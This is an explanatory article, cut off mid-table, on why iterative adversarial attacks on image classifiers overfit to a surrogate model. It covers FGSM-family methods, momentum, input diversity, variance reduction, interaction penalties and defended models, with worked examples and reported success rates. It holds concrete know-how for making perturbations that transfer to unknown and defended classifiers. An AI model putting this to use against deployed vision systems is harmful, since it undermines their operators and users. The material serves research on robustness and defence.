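# Why iterative adversarial attacks overfit to a surrogate model, and how dropout reduces the effect

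## Background: attacks computed on one model and used on another

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An alteration that fools one neural network often fools others, so attackers can compute it on a network whose workings they know, the surrogate model, and use it against a target model whose workings they do not know. They usually compute it in repeated small steps, each raising the surrogate's error. After enough steps, the alteration can come to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share. The attack then keeps improving against the surrogate but stalls or weakens against the target. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate, by analogy with a network that fits its training data too closely. One remedy is dropout, also borrowed from network training, in which the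 attacker randomly leaves out parts of the computation at each step.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to labels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that brought adversarial examples to wide attention, writes it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of labels. Most experiments on transfer use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, often at 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels, so m is 268,203. The network computes a score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the most probable label.

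The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image, y is its true label and p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to that label. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

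The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. It is a list of 268,203 numbers, one for each pixel value. A positive number means that raising that pixel value a little would raise the loss, and the size of the number is the rate at which the loss would rise. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

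*Intriguing properties of neural networks* posed the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that gives an image a chosen label, which means solving a slow optimisation problem for every image. Most later work on transfer turns this round. It fixes a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and looks for the highest loss within it:

maximise J(x_adv, y) subject to ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε

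The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest single entry, so the constraint limits each pixel individually and lets the attacker change all of them. The budget is usually 16 on the standard scale of 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used budgets of 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of such small changes to the number of pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude w, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε · n · w. The shift grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not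 linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold.

### White-box and transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. Black-box attackers lack this access, and some instead send the target many queries and use the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attack needs no queries, because the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate model and then gives the resulting image to the target. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute the success of transfer attacks to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around the same image. Because these boundaries are not identical, an attack can overfit to the surrogate.

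An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. On ImageNet this can be a small error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a label the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Targeted attacks are usually harder to transfer, and the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows them 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

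*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer only for images that already fool the surrogate. Its "fooling rate" is the share of those images that also fool the target. Wang and colleagues use the share of all adversarial images, and other researchers first discard photographs that the models misclassify even without a perturbation. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, point out that such choices can move a success rate by whole percentage points. A small gap between figures from two papers therefore means little, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

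### The fast gradient sign methods

The attacks in this literature nearly all descend from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It spends the entire budget in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function reduces each nonzero gradient entry to +1 or −1, so the corresponding pixel value moves by the full ε, however weakly the loss depends on it. This is the best possible attack within the ε limit if the model is linear, but in a deep network the gradient at the original image may poorly predict how the loss changes when pixel values move by 16 units.

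Kurakin and his co-authors replaced the single jump with a series of small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method is better known as I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size and T is the number of iterations. The Clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time, but its images often transfer to other models less well than those of FGSM.

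Dong, Liao and their co-authors added momentum, a standard device in optimisation, to get MI-FGSM. The attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) }

The total starts at zero. The gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so the method divides each one by its ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to put them on one scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at the usual μ = 1 the total is a plain sum of the normalised gradients so far.

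To see how the methods differ, suppose a pixel's original value is 100, with ε = 16 and α = 1.6. If its gradient is positive, FGSM raises it to 116 in one step. The table shows the same pixel over five steps of the two iterative methods. The gradient entries are invented and given in millionths, about the size that normalisation produces in an image of this resolution. Both methods use the same gradients to isolate the effect of momentum, but in a real attack the two images would become different, and so would their gradients.

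| Step | Normalised gradient | Pixel under I-FGSM | Running total g (μ = 1) | Pixel under MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 101.6 | +4 | 101.6 |
| 2 | +2 | 103.2 | +6 | 103.2 |
| 3 | −3 | 101.6 | +3 | 104.8 |
| 4 | −1 | 100.0 | +2 | 106.4 |
| 5 | −4 | 98.4 | −2 | 104.8 |

I-FGSM reverses direction as soon as the gradient changes sign, whereas MI-FGSM continues in the original direction for two more steps, until the opposing gradients outweigh those it has accumulated.

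With a budget ε of 16 and a step size α of 1.6, ten steps in one direction use up the budget exactly. A pixel that has climbed from 100 to 116 in ten steps would reach 117.6 on the eleventh, and clipping returns it to 116. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, plotted how much of the perturbation clipping removed over 50 steps of this size. They found that it removed nothing through step 10 and clearly began to remove some at step 11. Going beyond ten iterations can therefore mean two different experiments. Keeping α at 1.6 makes the effect of clipping grow, while shrinking α to ε/T spreads the same total distance over finer steps.

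Later experiments often combine momentum with two other changes. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced diverse inputs (DI). At each step, with probability p, the attacker resizes the current image to a random size and pads it randomly with zeros before computing the gradient. Otherwise the attacker uses the image unchanged, so p = 0 gives the original attack. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced translation invariance (TI), in which the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. Since small shifts barely alter a convolutional network's loss, the attacker can approximate this by computing a single gradient and smoothing it with a kernel, typically a 15 × 15 Gaussian,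 before taking the sign.

The name of a combined attack joins the names of its parts, so DI-TI-MI-FGSM is the momentum attack with DI and TI added. DI is now close to a default setting, although Jiang and Chen found that it helps attacks computed on ordinarily trained surrogates and often hurts attacks computed on adversarially trained ones.

### Defended models

Adversarial training, the most common defence, puts perturbed images into the training data. In its general form it solves a problem with two layers:

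minimise over the weights: the average over images of max J(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each training step attacks the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbed image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack and cut one network's error on FGSM images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

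Part of such a gain can be illusory. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an Inception v3 network (a widely used image classifier) that had trained on one-step attacks. Its loss surface had become sharply curved close to the images, so a single gradient pointed in a poor direction and the one-step attack produced feeble perturbations. The network misclassified 26.6% of the one-step images computed on itself, but 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception v4. When the attacker first took a random step worth half the budget, to get clear of the curved region, the white-box figure rose to 64.8%. ("Catastrophic overfitting", the name for a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during one-step adversarial training, is a different phenomenon from overfitting to the surrogate, because it happens to a network's weights and not to a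 perturbation.)

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which the network also trains on perturbed images computed on other, fixed networks. Changes to its own weights during training cannot weaken those images. Three of the resulting models, Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens, appear throughout the transfer literature. The digit after "ens" is the number of sources of perturbed images, including the network being trained, so Inc-v3ens3 used two outside networks and Inc-v3ens4 used three. Against the worst of 20 transferred attacks, the undefended Inception v3 had an error rate of 51.2%, the version with one-step adversarial training 40.8%, and the two ensemble-trained versions 34.0% and 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble-trained models are still not safe from a white-box iterative attack.

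Feature denoising adds blocks between a network's layers to smooth the intermediate feature maps, where a perturbation shows up as noise. The whole network also goes through adversarial training. In their 2021 experiments, Xie and colleagues computed DI-TI-MI-FGSM images on four ordinary networks at once. The images fooled the three ensemble-trained models between 75.6% and 80.0% of the time, but fooled three models from the feature-denoising work, one of them a baseline without the denoising blocks, only 4.3% to 6.3% of the time. Defended models therefore vary widely in robustness, and an average over them depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks.

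Input purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The simplest versions compress the image as a JPEG, or resize and pad it at random. Others use a second network. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) learns to remove perturbations so that the classifier's internal features match those of the clean image. The neural representation purifier (NRP) is also trained to remove perturbations. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Wang and colleagues include HGD, NRP and DiffPure in their benchmark, along with an adversarially trained model and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote.

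### Dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting during training. A network with millions of weights can fit accidental details of its training images and then do worse on new ones, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense. In the method that Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2014, each training step sets each of the network's units to zero with probability γ. The step computes the loss and the gradient through the remaining units and updates the weights, and the next step draws a new selection. This keeps units from becoming dependent on particular other units. After training, all the units stay on, and scaling by 1 − γ keeps their average contribution the same as during training.

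Goodfellow and colleagues reported that dropout, like other general-purpose regularisers, does not significantly reduce a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Dropout can still help in a transfer attack, where the attacker keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and optimises the 268,203 adjustable numbers in the perturbation. In their momentum paper, Dong and colleagues compared computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer to a new network as generalisation. An attacker using dropout randomly zeroes pixels, features or gradient terms while computing each update to the image, to keep the perturbation from fitting one network too closely.

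## How repeated gradient steps fit a perturbation to one model

### The analogy with training a network

Dong and colleagues compared attacking with training in their momentum paper. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) set out that comparison term by term in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. In the table below, generalisation means a network's ability to do well on data outside its training set.

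| Training a network | Computing a perturbation for transfer |
|---|---|
| Weights | Perturbation |
| Training data | Surrogate model |
| Test data | Target model |
| Training loss falls | Surrogate's loss rises |
| Generalisation | Transfer |
| Better optimisation algorithm | Momentum and similar changes to the update |
| Data augmentation | Model augmentation |

When a network overfits, its training loss keeps falling while its test loss levels off and then rises. The directions are reversed when an attack overfits to a surrogate, because the attacker is trying to raise the loss. The surrogate's loss keeps rising while the loss on other models levels off and then falls.

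The last two rows of the table show how Lin and colleagues put the analogy to use. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. In model augmentation, the attacker looks for a change to the image that hardly affects a network's loss, and treats the network combined with that change as an additional model. Multiplying all pixel values by a constant is one such change. Four networks' average loss over 1,000 images stayed nearly level for constants between 0.1 and 1.3.

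The analogy is weakest on the amount of data. An attacker with a single surrogate has a training set of one example. A network with 268,203 weights would learn nothing useful from one labelled photograph, but a perturbation of 268,203 numbers computed on one surrogate often fools other networks. A surrogate carries far more information than a photograph because it has learned from a large image collection, often the same one the target learned from.

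Statistical theory can bound the gap between training and test loss when the examples in both sets are drawn independently from one distribution. Those bounds do not apply to the gap between surrogate and target loss, because attackers choose their surrogates by hand and the target may have a different architecture or have been adversarially trained. An attacker with one surrogate also has no validation set, the held-back data used to decide when to stop training a network, though a second surrogate could serve as one.

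The analogy therefore suggests remedies, but it does not explain what in the surrogate the perturbation fits. A very small example shows the mechanism.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that a perturbation consists of only two numbers, a and b, and that the budget keeps each of them between −1 and 1. The two models have these invented losses:

surrogate loss = a + ab − 0.6b

target loss = a − b

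Both losses are zero for the unperturbed input. Near that point, raising a and lowering b increases both losses. The important difference is the product ab, which appears only in the surrogate.

The attacker takes gradient steps of size 0.25 from (0, 0), without the sign function. The surrogate's gradient is 1 + b with respect to a and a − 0.6 with respect to b, so the first step adds 0.25 to a and subtracts 0.15 from b. The table shows the attack's progress until a and b stop changing.

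| Step | a | b | Surrogate loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.26 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | just under 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.00 |

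The surrogate's loss rises at every step, but the target's loss rises for five steps and then falls by 0.1 per step until it reaches zero. If the target gives a wrong answer whenever its loss exceeds 1, the attack succeeds after steps 4, 5 and 6 and fails after every later step.

The turn comes from the product ab. While a and b are both small, their product is much smaller, so the terms that the two models share determine the direction. Once a exceeds 0.6, the surrogate's gradient for b becomes positive, because raising b now adds more to the surrogate's loss through ab than it subtracts through −0.6b. The attack starts to raise b, which lowers the target's loss. For a while, the continuing growth of a masks this decrease. At step 5, a reaches its limit, and from then on only b can still change.

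FGSM would use the whole budget in one step along the signs of the first gradient and land on (1, −1). The surrogate's loss there is 0.6, but the target's loss is 2, its maximum. I-FGSM with steps of 0.25 behaves much like the plain gradient attack. The target's loss rises to 1.5 at steps 3 and 4, then falls to zero at step 10. In this example, as often in real experiments, the one-step attack is weaker than the iterative ones on the surrogate but stronger on the target.

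Lin and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of I-FGSM to its greedy updates, which usually lead it into "poor local maxima". In the example, however, the attack reaches the surrogate's highest loss within the budget, and this maximum is poor only for the target. A better optimiser would just have reached the same point sooner.

### Sharp maxima

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) attributes overfitting to the shape of the surrogate's loss around the final adversarial image. A maximum is sharp if the loss drops quickly as the image moves away from it, and flat if the loss stays high throughout the neighbourhood. An iterative attack maximises only the loss at the current image, so it may well reach a sharp maximum.

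The argument then treats the target as a slightly altered surrogate. Altering the network's weights a little moves the peaks of its loss. An image on a narrow peak stays where it was while the peak moves away, and its loss may drop far enough for the network to classify it correctly again. An image in the middle of a broad plateau still has a high loss after the same alteration. (Qin and colleagues write the attack as a minimisation, so their sharp minima are sharp maxima in the terms used here.)

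Their illustration of this is a schematic drawing with a single input variable. For real images they measured flatness on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They moved each adversarial image x_adv a distance r in a random direction d and recorded the change in loss:

f(r) = J(x_adv + r·d, y) − J(x_adv, y)

They averaged this over 20 directions and compared four existing attacks, including I-FGSM, with versions designed to find flat regions. The modified attacks ended in flatter regions, and most of their images also transferred better. Over 12 pairs of surrogate and target, the average success rate of I-FGSM after 400 steps rose by about nine percentage points, but the gain varied greatly between pairs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, it was 22.4 points. With VGG-16 (an older and simpler network) as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the success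 rate fell from 53.7% to 53.0%.

This argument concerns changes to the weights, but the plots show changes to the image. In a network's first layer the two are partly interchangeable, because a small change to the weights can have the same effect on the layer's output as a small change to the image. Weight changes in deeper layers have no such simple counterpart. A target with another architecture also differs from the surrogate by much more than a small change to the weights, so the argument applies most directly to separately trained models with the same architecture.

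Random directions are also a weak test of sharpness. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, the average over random directions reflects the typical curvature, and a few very steep directions hardly affect it. The model that replaces the surrogate could differ from it in those steep directions.

In the two-number example, the points where the surrogate's loss is flatter also transfer better. If a and b can each change by up to 0.2, ignoring the budget, the surrogate's loss can fall by at most 0.12 from FGSM's point (1, −1), 0.20 from the point at step 5, and 0.44 from the final point. The target's losses at these three points are 2, 1.20 and 0.

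### Rough gradients specific to the model

Wu, Zhu and Tai (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, examine the gradients that the attack follows. A network's gradient can change considerably between two nearly identical images. Part of the gradient reflects features that other classifiers also use, and this part varies slowly between neighbouring images. The rest is a local fluctuation specific to the network. The sign function can amplify this fluctuation because, where the shared part of a gradient entry is weak, the fluctuation determines the sign and the pixel still moves by the full step size.

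If this is right, averaging the gradient over a small neighbourhood should remove much of the fluctuation and keep the shared part. Their variance-reduced (VR) attack does this by adding random Gaussian noise ξ to the current image and averaging over many draws of it:

g = average over ξ of ∇ₓJ(x + δ + ξ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation so far.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, later compared the VR attack with a plain iterative attack, running both for 100 steps with a budget of 16. On a ResNet-34 surrogate, VR raised the success rate on all seven undefended targets by between 22 and 34 points. Against Inception v4, the rate rose from 24.2% to 58.3%. For a fair comparison, they scored each attack at its most transferable step instead of its last, because the momentum attack's transfer had peaked at an intermediate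 step. Running for too many steps therefore does not by itself explain the plain attack's lower success rate.

The result is good evidence that smoothing helps, but it does not show that roughness is the reason. The average loss over nearby images is high only if the loss is high at most of them, so the VR attack also moves towards flat maxima. Qin and colleagues' explanation therefore predicts the same improvement.

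Roughness also does not easily explain why a target's loss would fall. Fluctuations that changed at random from step to step would tend to cancel over many steps. They would slow the rise of the target's loss, but reversing it requires repeated pushes in the same harmful direction. The losses in the two-number example are smooth, yet the attack still overfits because the term ab pushes b upward at every step from the fourth on.

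### Interactions inside the perturbation

Wang and colleagues propose that an overfitted perturbation depends on its parts working together. For instance, changes to several pixels might form an edge that raises the surrogate's loss only when the whole edge is present. A different model may not respond to that exact pattern, in which case the separate changes have little effect.

To measure such cooperation they borrow from game theory, treating the parts of the perturbation as players in a team. For a set S of parts, the utility v(S) is the score margin by which the surrogate gets the answer wrong when the attacker applies only those parts:

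v(S) = highest logit among the wrong labels − logit of the true label

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a team's winnings, assigns each part its share of the total. Imagine adding the n parts one by one in random order and noting how much the utility rises when part i joins. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of this rise over all possible orders:

φ(i | Ω) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

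The sum is over all sets S that do not contain i, and Ω is the full set of parts. The parts' shares add up to v(Ω) − v(∅), the effect of the whole perturbation.

The interaction between parts i and j compares what they contribute as a pair with what each contributes in the absence of the other:

I(i, j) = φ(pair ij) − [ φ(i without j) + φ(j without i) ]

This works out to a weighted average, over all sets S of other parts, of

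v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction is positive if the two parts achieve more together than separately, and negative if they achieve less. The two-number example has only two parts, so S can only be the empty set. With the surrogate's loss as the utility, the interaction is the product ab. It is −1 for the FGSM perturbation, −0.22 at step 4 of the iterative attack and +1 at the end.

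Computing the interactions pair by pair is out of the question for a real image, because the number of sets S doubles with every added part. Wang and colleagues proved a shortcut for the average over all pairs:

average I = (1 / (n − 1)) · average over i of [ v(Ω) − v(Ω without i) − v({i}) + v(∅) ]

They also divided the image into a 16 × 16 grid and treated each of the 256 regions as one part, which reduces the computation to 514 evaluations of the network. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), which extends the interaction account to more attacks, uses the same grid. On an image of 299 × 299 pixels, each region is about 19 pixels across, and the method doesn't measure interactions between pixels within a region. This omission may be serious, because Wang and colleagues note that adjacent parts usually interact far more strongly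 than distant ones.

#### What the proof covers

Wang and colleagues proved that, on average, a multi-step attack produces larger interactions than a one-step attack of comparable size. The proof uses the Hessian H of the loss, a table of second derivatives whose entry H_ij states how fast the gradient at pixel i changes when pixel j changes. For small perturbations, the interaction between two pixels is approximately

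I(i, j) ≈ δ_i · H_ij · δ_j

Let g be the gradient at the original image. A single large step gives δ = αT·g. An attack that takes T small steps recomputes the gradient after each one, and every move changes that gradient by H times the move. Adding up all the steps gives

δ ≈ αT·g + ½ α²T(T − 1)·Hg

The second term turns the perturbation towards directions in which the gradient grows as the attack proceeds. Substituting the perturbation into the formula for the interaction and summing over all pairs of pixels gives the one-step total plus α³T²(T − 1)·‖Hg‖₂², where ‖·‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the extra steps cannot reduce the total. The total includes each pixel paired with itself, and the proof needs a further assumption to exclude those pairs.

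The proof covers plain gradient steps, without the sign function, normalisation or clipping. It assumes that the perturbation and the entries of H are small, and so drops all higher-order terms. It also assumes that a pixel's effect on its own gradient is negligible next to the combined effect of all the other pixels. Wang and colleagues checked the assumptions about H on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images. For this check they replaced the networks' usual activation function with a smooth one, because the original networks have kinks where second derivatives do not exist.

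Dropping the higher powers of H requires the total step length αT to be small relative to the strongest curvature in any direction, which is a stricter condition than H having small entries. For example, a matrix with 268,203 rows and columns in which every entry is 1/268,203 equals its own square, so its higher powers never shrink. Wang and colleagues also tested the conclusion directly on ImageNet images. With perturbations of equal size, the multi-step attack on ResNet-32 and DenseNet-121 tended to show larger interactions than the one-step attack.

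Perturbations need to be compared at equal size, because interactions grow with the perturbation. In the two-number example, four steps of 0.25 lead to (0.84, −0.26), whose interaction is −0.22. One step four times as long leads to (1, −0.6), which has an interaction of −0.60 but is also a longer perturbation. Shortened to the length of the four-step perturbation, it has an interaction of −0.34 and a target loss of 1.20, compared with 1.09 for the four-step version.

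The proof does not involve the target model. The claim that larger interactions are associated with worse transfer is separate and rests on empirical evidence.

#### The measured correlation

To test the claim, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets and applied them to the models in the other family, giving eight surrogate-target pairs. They varied how heavily the attack penalised large perturbations, but stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same overall size, so that the perturbations differed in structure but not in size. For each setting, they averaged the interaction on the surrogate and the increase in the target's score margin over the test images. Settings with larger interactions had smaller increases on the target.

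Each point in such a plot is an average over many images, and all the points come from variants of one attack, so the correlation does not show that, for a given image, the perturbation with the smaller interaction will transfer better. Comparing different attacks is a harder test. Wang and colleagues measured the interactions of the plain iterative attack, the VR attack and the skip gradient method (SGM), which changes how gradients flow backwards through a network's shortcut connections. The last column of the table gives the number of undefended targets on which VR or SGM had the higher success rate in their experiments.

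| Surrogate | Interaction, plain attack | Interaction, VR | Interaction, SGM | Better transfer, VR or SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | 0.097 | −0.012 | SGM on 6 of 7 targets |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.270 | 0.037 | VR on 4 of 6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.395 | VR on 6 of 7 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.137 | 0.308 | VR on 4 of 6 |

VR and SGM both have much smaller interactions than the plain attack, and both transfer better. For three of the surrogates, whichever of the two has the smaller interaction transfers better to most targets. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, however, SGM has by far the smaller interaction but transfers worse than VR to four of the six targets. Interaction size is therefore a fairly good way to tell attacks that transfer well from those that don't, but it doesn't reliably rank the better attacks.

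Wang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for interactions from the loss that the attack maximises. This raised the transfer success rate from 37.6% to 63.0% for attacks from DenseNet-201 to Inception v4, and from 9.8% to 29.8% for attacks from ResNet-34 to the defended Inc-v3ens3. Heavier penalties generally improved transfer.

This is the best evidence for the account, but the penalty affects more than just the interactions. To estimate the penalty, the attack picks 32 of the 256 regions at random and computes the margin once without the perturbation in those regions and once with it only there. It repeats this 32 times per step, so its gradient also averages over many incomplete versions of the perturbation, which could improve transfer by itself. The penalty is also computed from the surrogate's score margins, and lowering it means raising the margins of incomplete perturbations.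 This may be why perturbations that Wang and colleagues computed from the penalty alone, without a classification loss, still transferred moderately well.

### Gradient alignment

Sharpness, roughness and interactions are all properties of the surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, bring in the target by comparing the gradients of the two models. They assume that the target's loss is approximately linear around the original image, and they limit the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ of the perturbation instead of its largest entry. The best perturbation for the surrogate then points along the surrogate's gradient, and it raises the target's loss by

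ε · (∇J_sur · ∇J_tar) / ‖∇J_sur‖₂ ≤ ε · ‖∇J_tar‖₂

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. The right-hand side is what a white-box attack on the target would achieve. Dividing the left side by the right gives

R = (∇J_sur · ∇J_tar) / (‖∇J_sur‖₂ · ‖∇J_tar‖₂)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if the attack on the surrogate helps the target. A transfer attack thus depends on this angle and on the length of the target's gradient, which measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack.

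Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers much smaller than the networks in the ImageNet experiments. One task was to tell handwritten eights from nines, with 5,900 training images for the target and a different 5,900 for the surrogate. The other was to detect malicious Android applications. They used linear models, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks with two hidden layers, each in a simpler and a more complex version. When two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar and transfer came closer to white-box success. These correlations were statistically significant.

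They also found that simpler surrogates transfer better. For every type of classifier whose gradients they could compute, the strongly regularised version, which training forces to vary smoothly, was the better surrogate on average. To explain this, they trained the same classifier on ten different samples of the data and measured the variance of its loss:

V = average of J² − (average of J)²

The loss of a complex model and the positions of its maxima change a great deal when the model is trained on a different sample. An attack on one trained version can therefore end in a local maximum that another version does not have.

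This resembles Qin and colleagues' picture of a peak that moves when the weights change, and it gives the learning analogy a firmer basis. The surrogate is one draw from all the models that the training procedure might have produced. An attacker would like a perturbation that works on most of them, but can only optimise against the surrogate. The variance V indicates how unrepresentative a single draw is likely to be, but it describes only differences due to the choice of training data, not differences in architecture or defence.

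The alignment account cannot show how transfer changes during an iterative attack. Demontis and colleagues measured the angle at unmodified images, and their derivation treats the target's loss as linear. Both choices are reasonable for small steps. In the two-number example, the gradients start out almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.97, so an attacker who measured alignment only at the start would expect nearly perfect transfer. After four steps the cosine is down to 0.46. From step 5 on, clipping stops a from changing, and the rest of the update has a cosine of −0.71 with the target's gradient.

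### Whether the explanations compete

For a plain gradient attack with small steps, a single step changes the target's loss by about

α · (∇J_sur · ∇J_tar)

with both gradients taken at the current image. As long as clipping does not interfere, the target's loss begins to fall when the angle between the gradients exceeds 90 degrees. Alignment measured along the attack's path is therefore close to a restatement of overfitting. It states when the harm begins, and leaves open why the two gradients drift apart.

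The other three accounts are possible explanations of the drift, and they overlap because all of them concern how the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. I-FGSM can do worse than FGSM only if the gradient changes. If the gradient's sign at each pixel stayed the same at every step, I-FGSM would move each pixel in one direction until it reached the limit, and would produce the same image as FGSM. In the example, the single term ab changes the gradient's direction, makes the final maximum sharp and produces the positive interaction.

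The accounts still measure different things. The interaction formula measures the curvature of the loss along the line from the original image to the adversarial one, excluding the curvature from each pixel alone. Qin and colleagues' plots show how the loss changes around the end point, in directions unrelated to the attack. Roughness means rapid changes in the gradient anywhere along the way. A surrogate could have a smooth loss that bends strongly in one direction, like the one in the example, or a rough loss that hardly bends overall.

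The three accounts also differ in what they can explain. Roughness explains well why transfer is weak from the first step on, including for FGSM, but it does not easily explain why transfer falls later. Interactions explain that fall better because they involve products of pixel changes, which are negligible early in an attack and grow faster than the changes themselves. Sharpness describes where the attack ends up, and explains why the resulting image might not fool even a closely related model.

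All three need a further assumption about the target. If the target's loss also contained the term ab, the last steps of the example would raise both losses, even though the sharpness and interaction measured on the surrogate would be the same. Curvature in the surrogate's loss therefore harms transfer only if the target's loss lacks it. Wang and colleagues' correlation suggests that, across models trained on the same images, the separate effects of image regions are more similar than their combined effects. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to the networks they compared, and the pattern need not hold to the same degree for a defended model.

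The experiments with remedies are consistent with a partly shared cause. VR smooths the gradient and also lowers interactions. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this effect, assuming that gradient fluctuations behave like independent random noise. They also proved that a modified form of momentum halves the extra interaction that repeated steps create. When they combined momentum, VR, SGM and the interaction penalty in one attack from ResNet-34, success against Inception-ResNet v2 reached 69.8%, compared with 53.6% for SGM and 48.9% for VR. Success rates alone don't show whether each remedy removes only part of the same problem or the remedies act on partly distinct problems.

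## How success on undefended models changes with the number of iterations

### One step against ten

Early experiments on ImageNet suggested that extra steps can hurt transfer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that multi-step attacks were "somewhat less transferable" than single-step ones and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice against a black-box target.

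A year later, Dong and colleagues measured the gap on 1,000 photographs that all their models classified correctly. The table shows success rates in per cent for attacks computed on Inception v3 with a budget of 16. The two iterative methods ran for ten iterations.

| Model attacked | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
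| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
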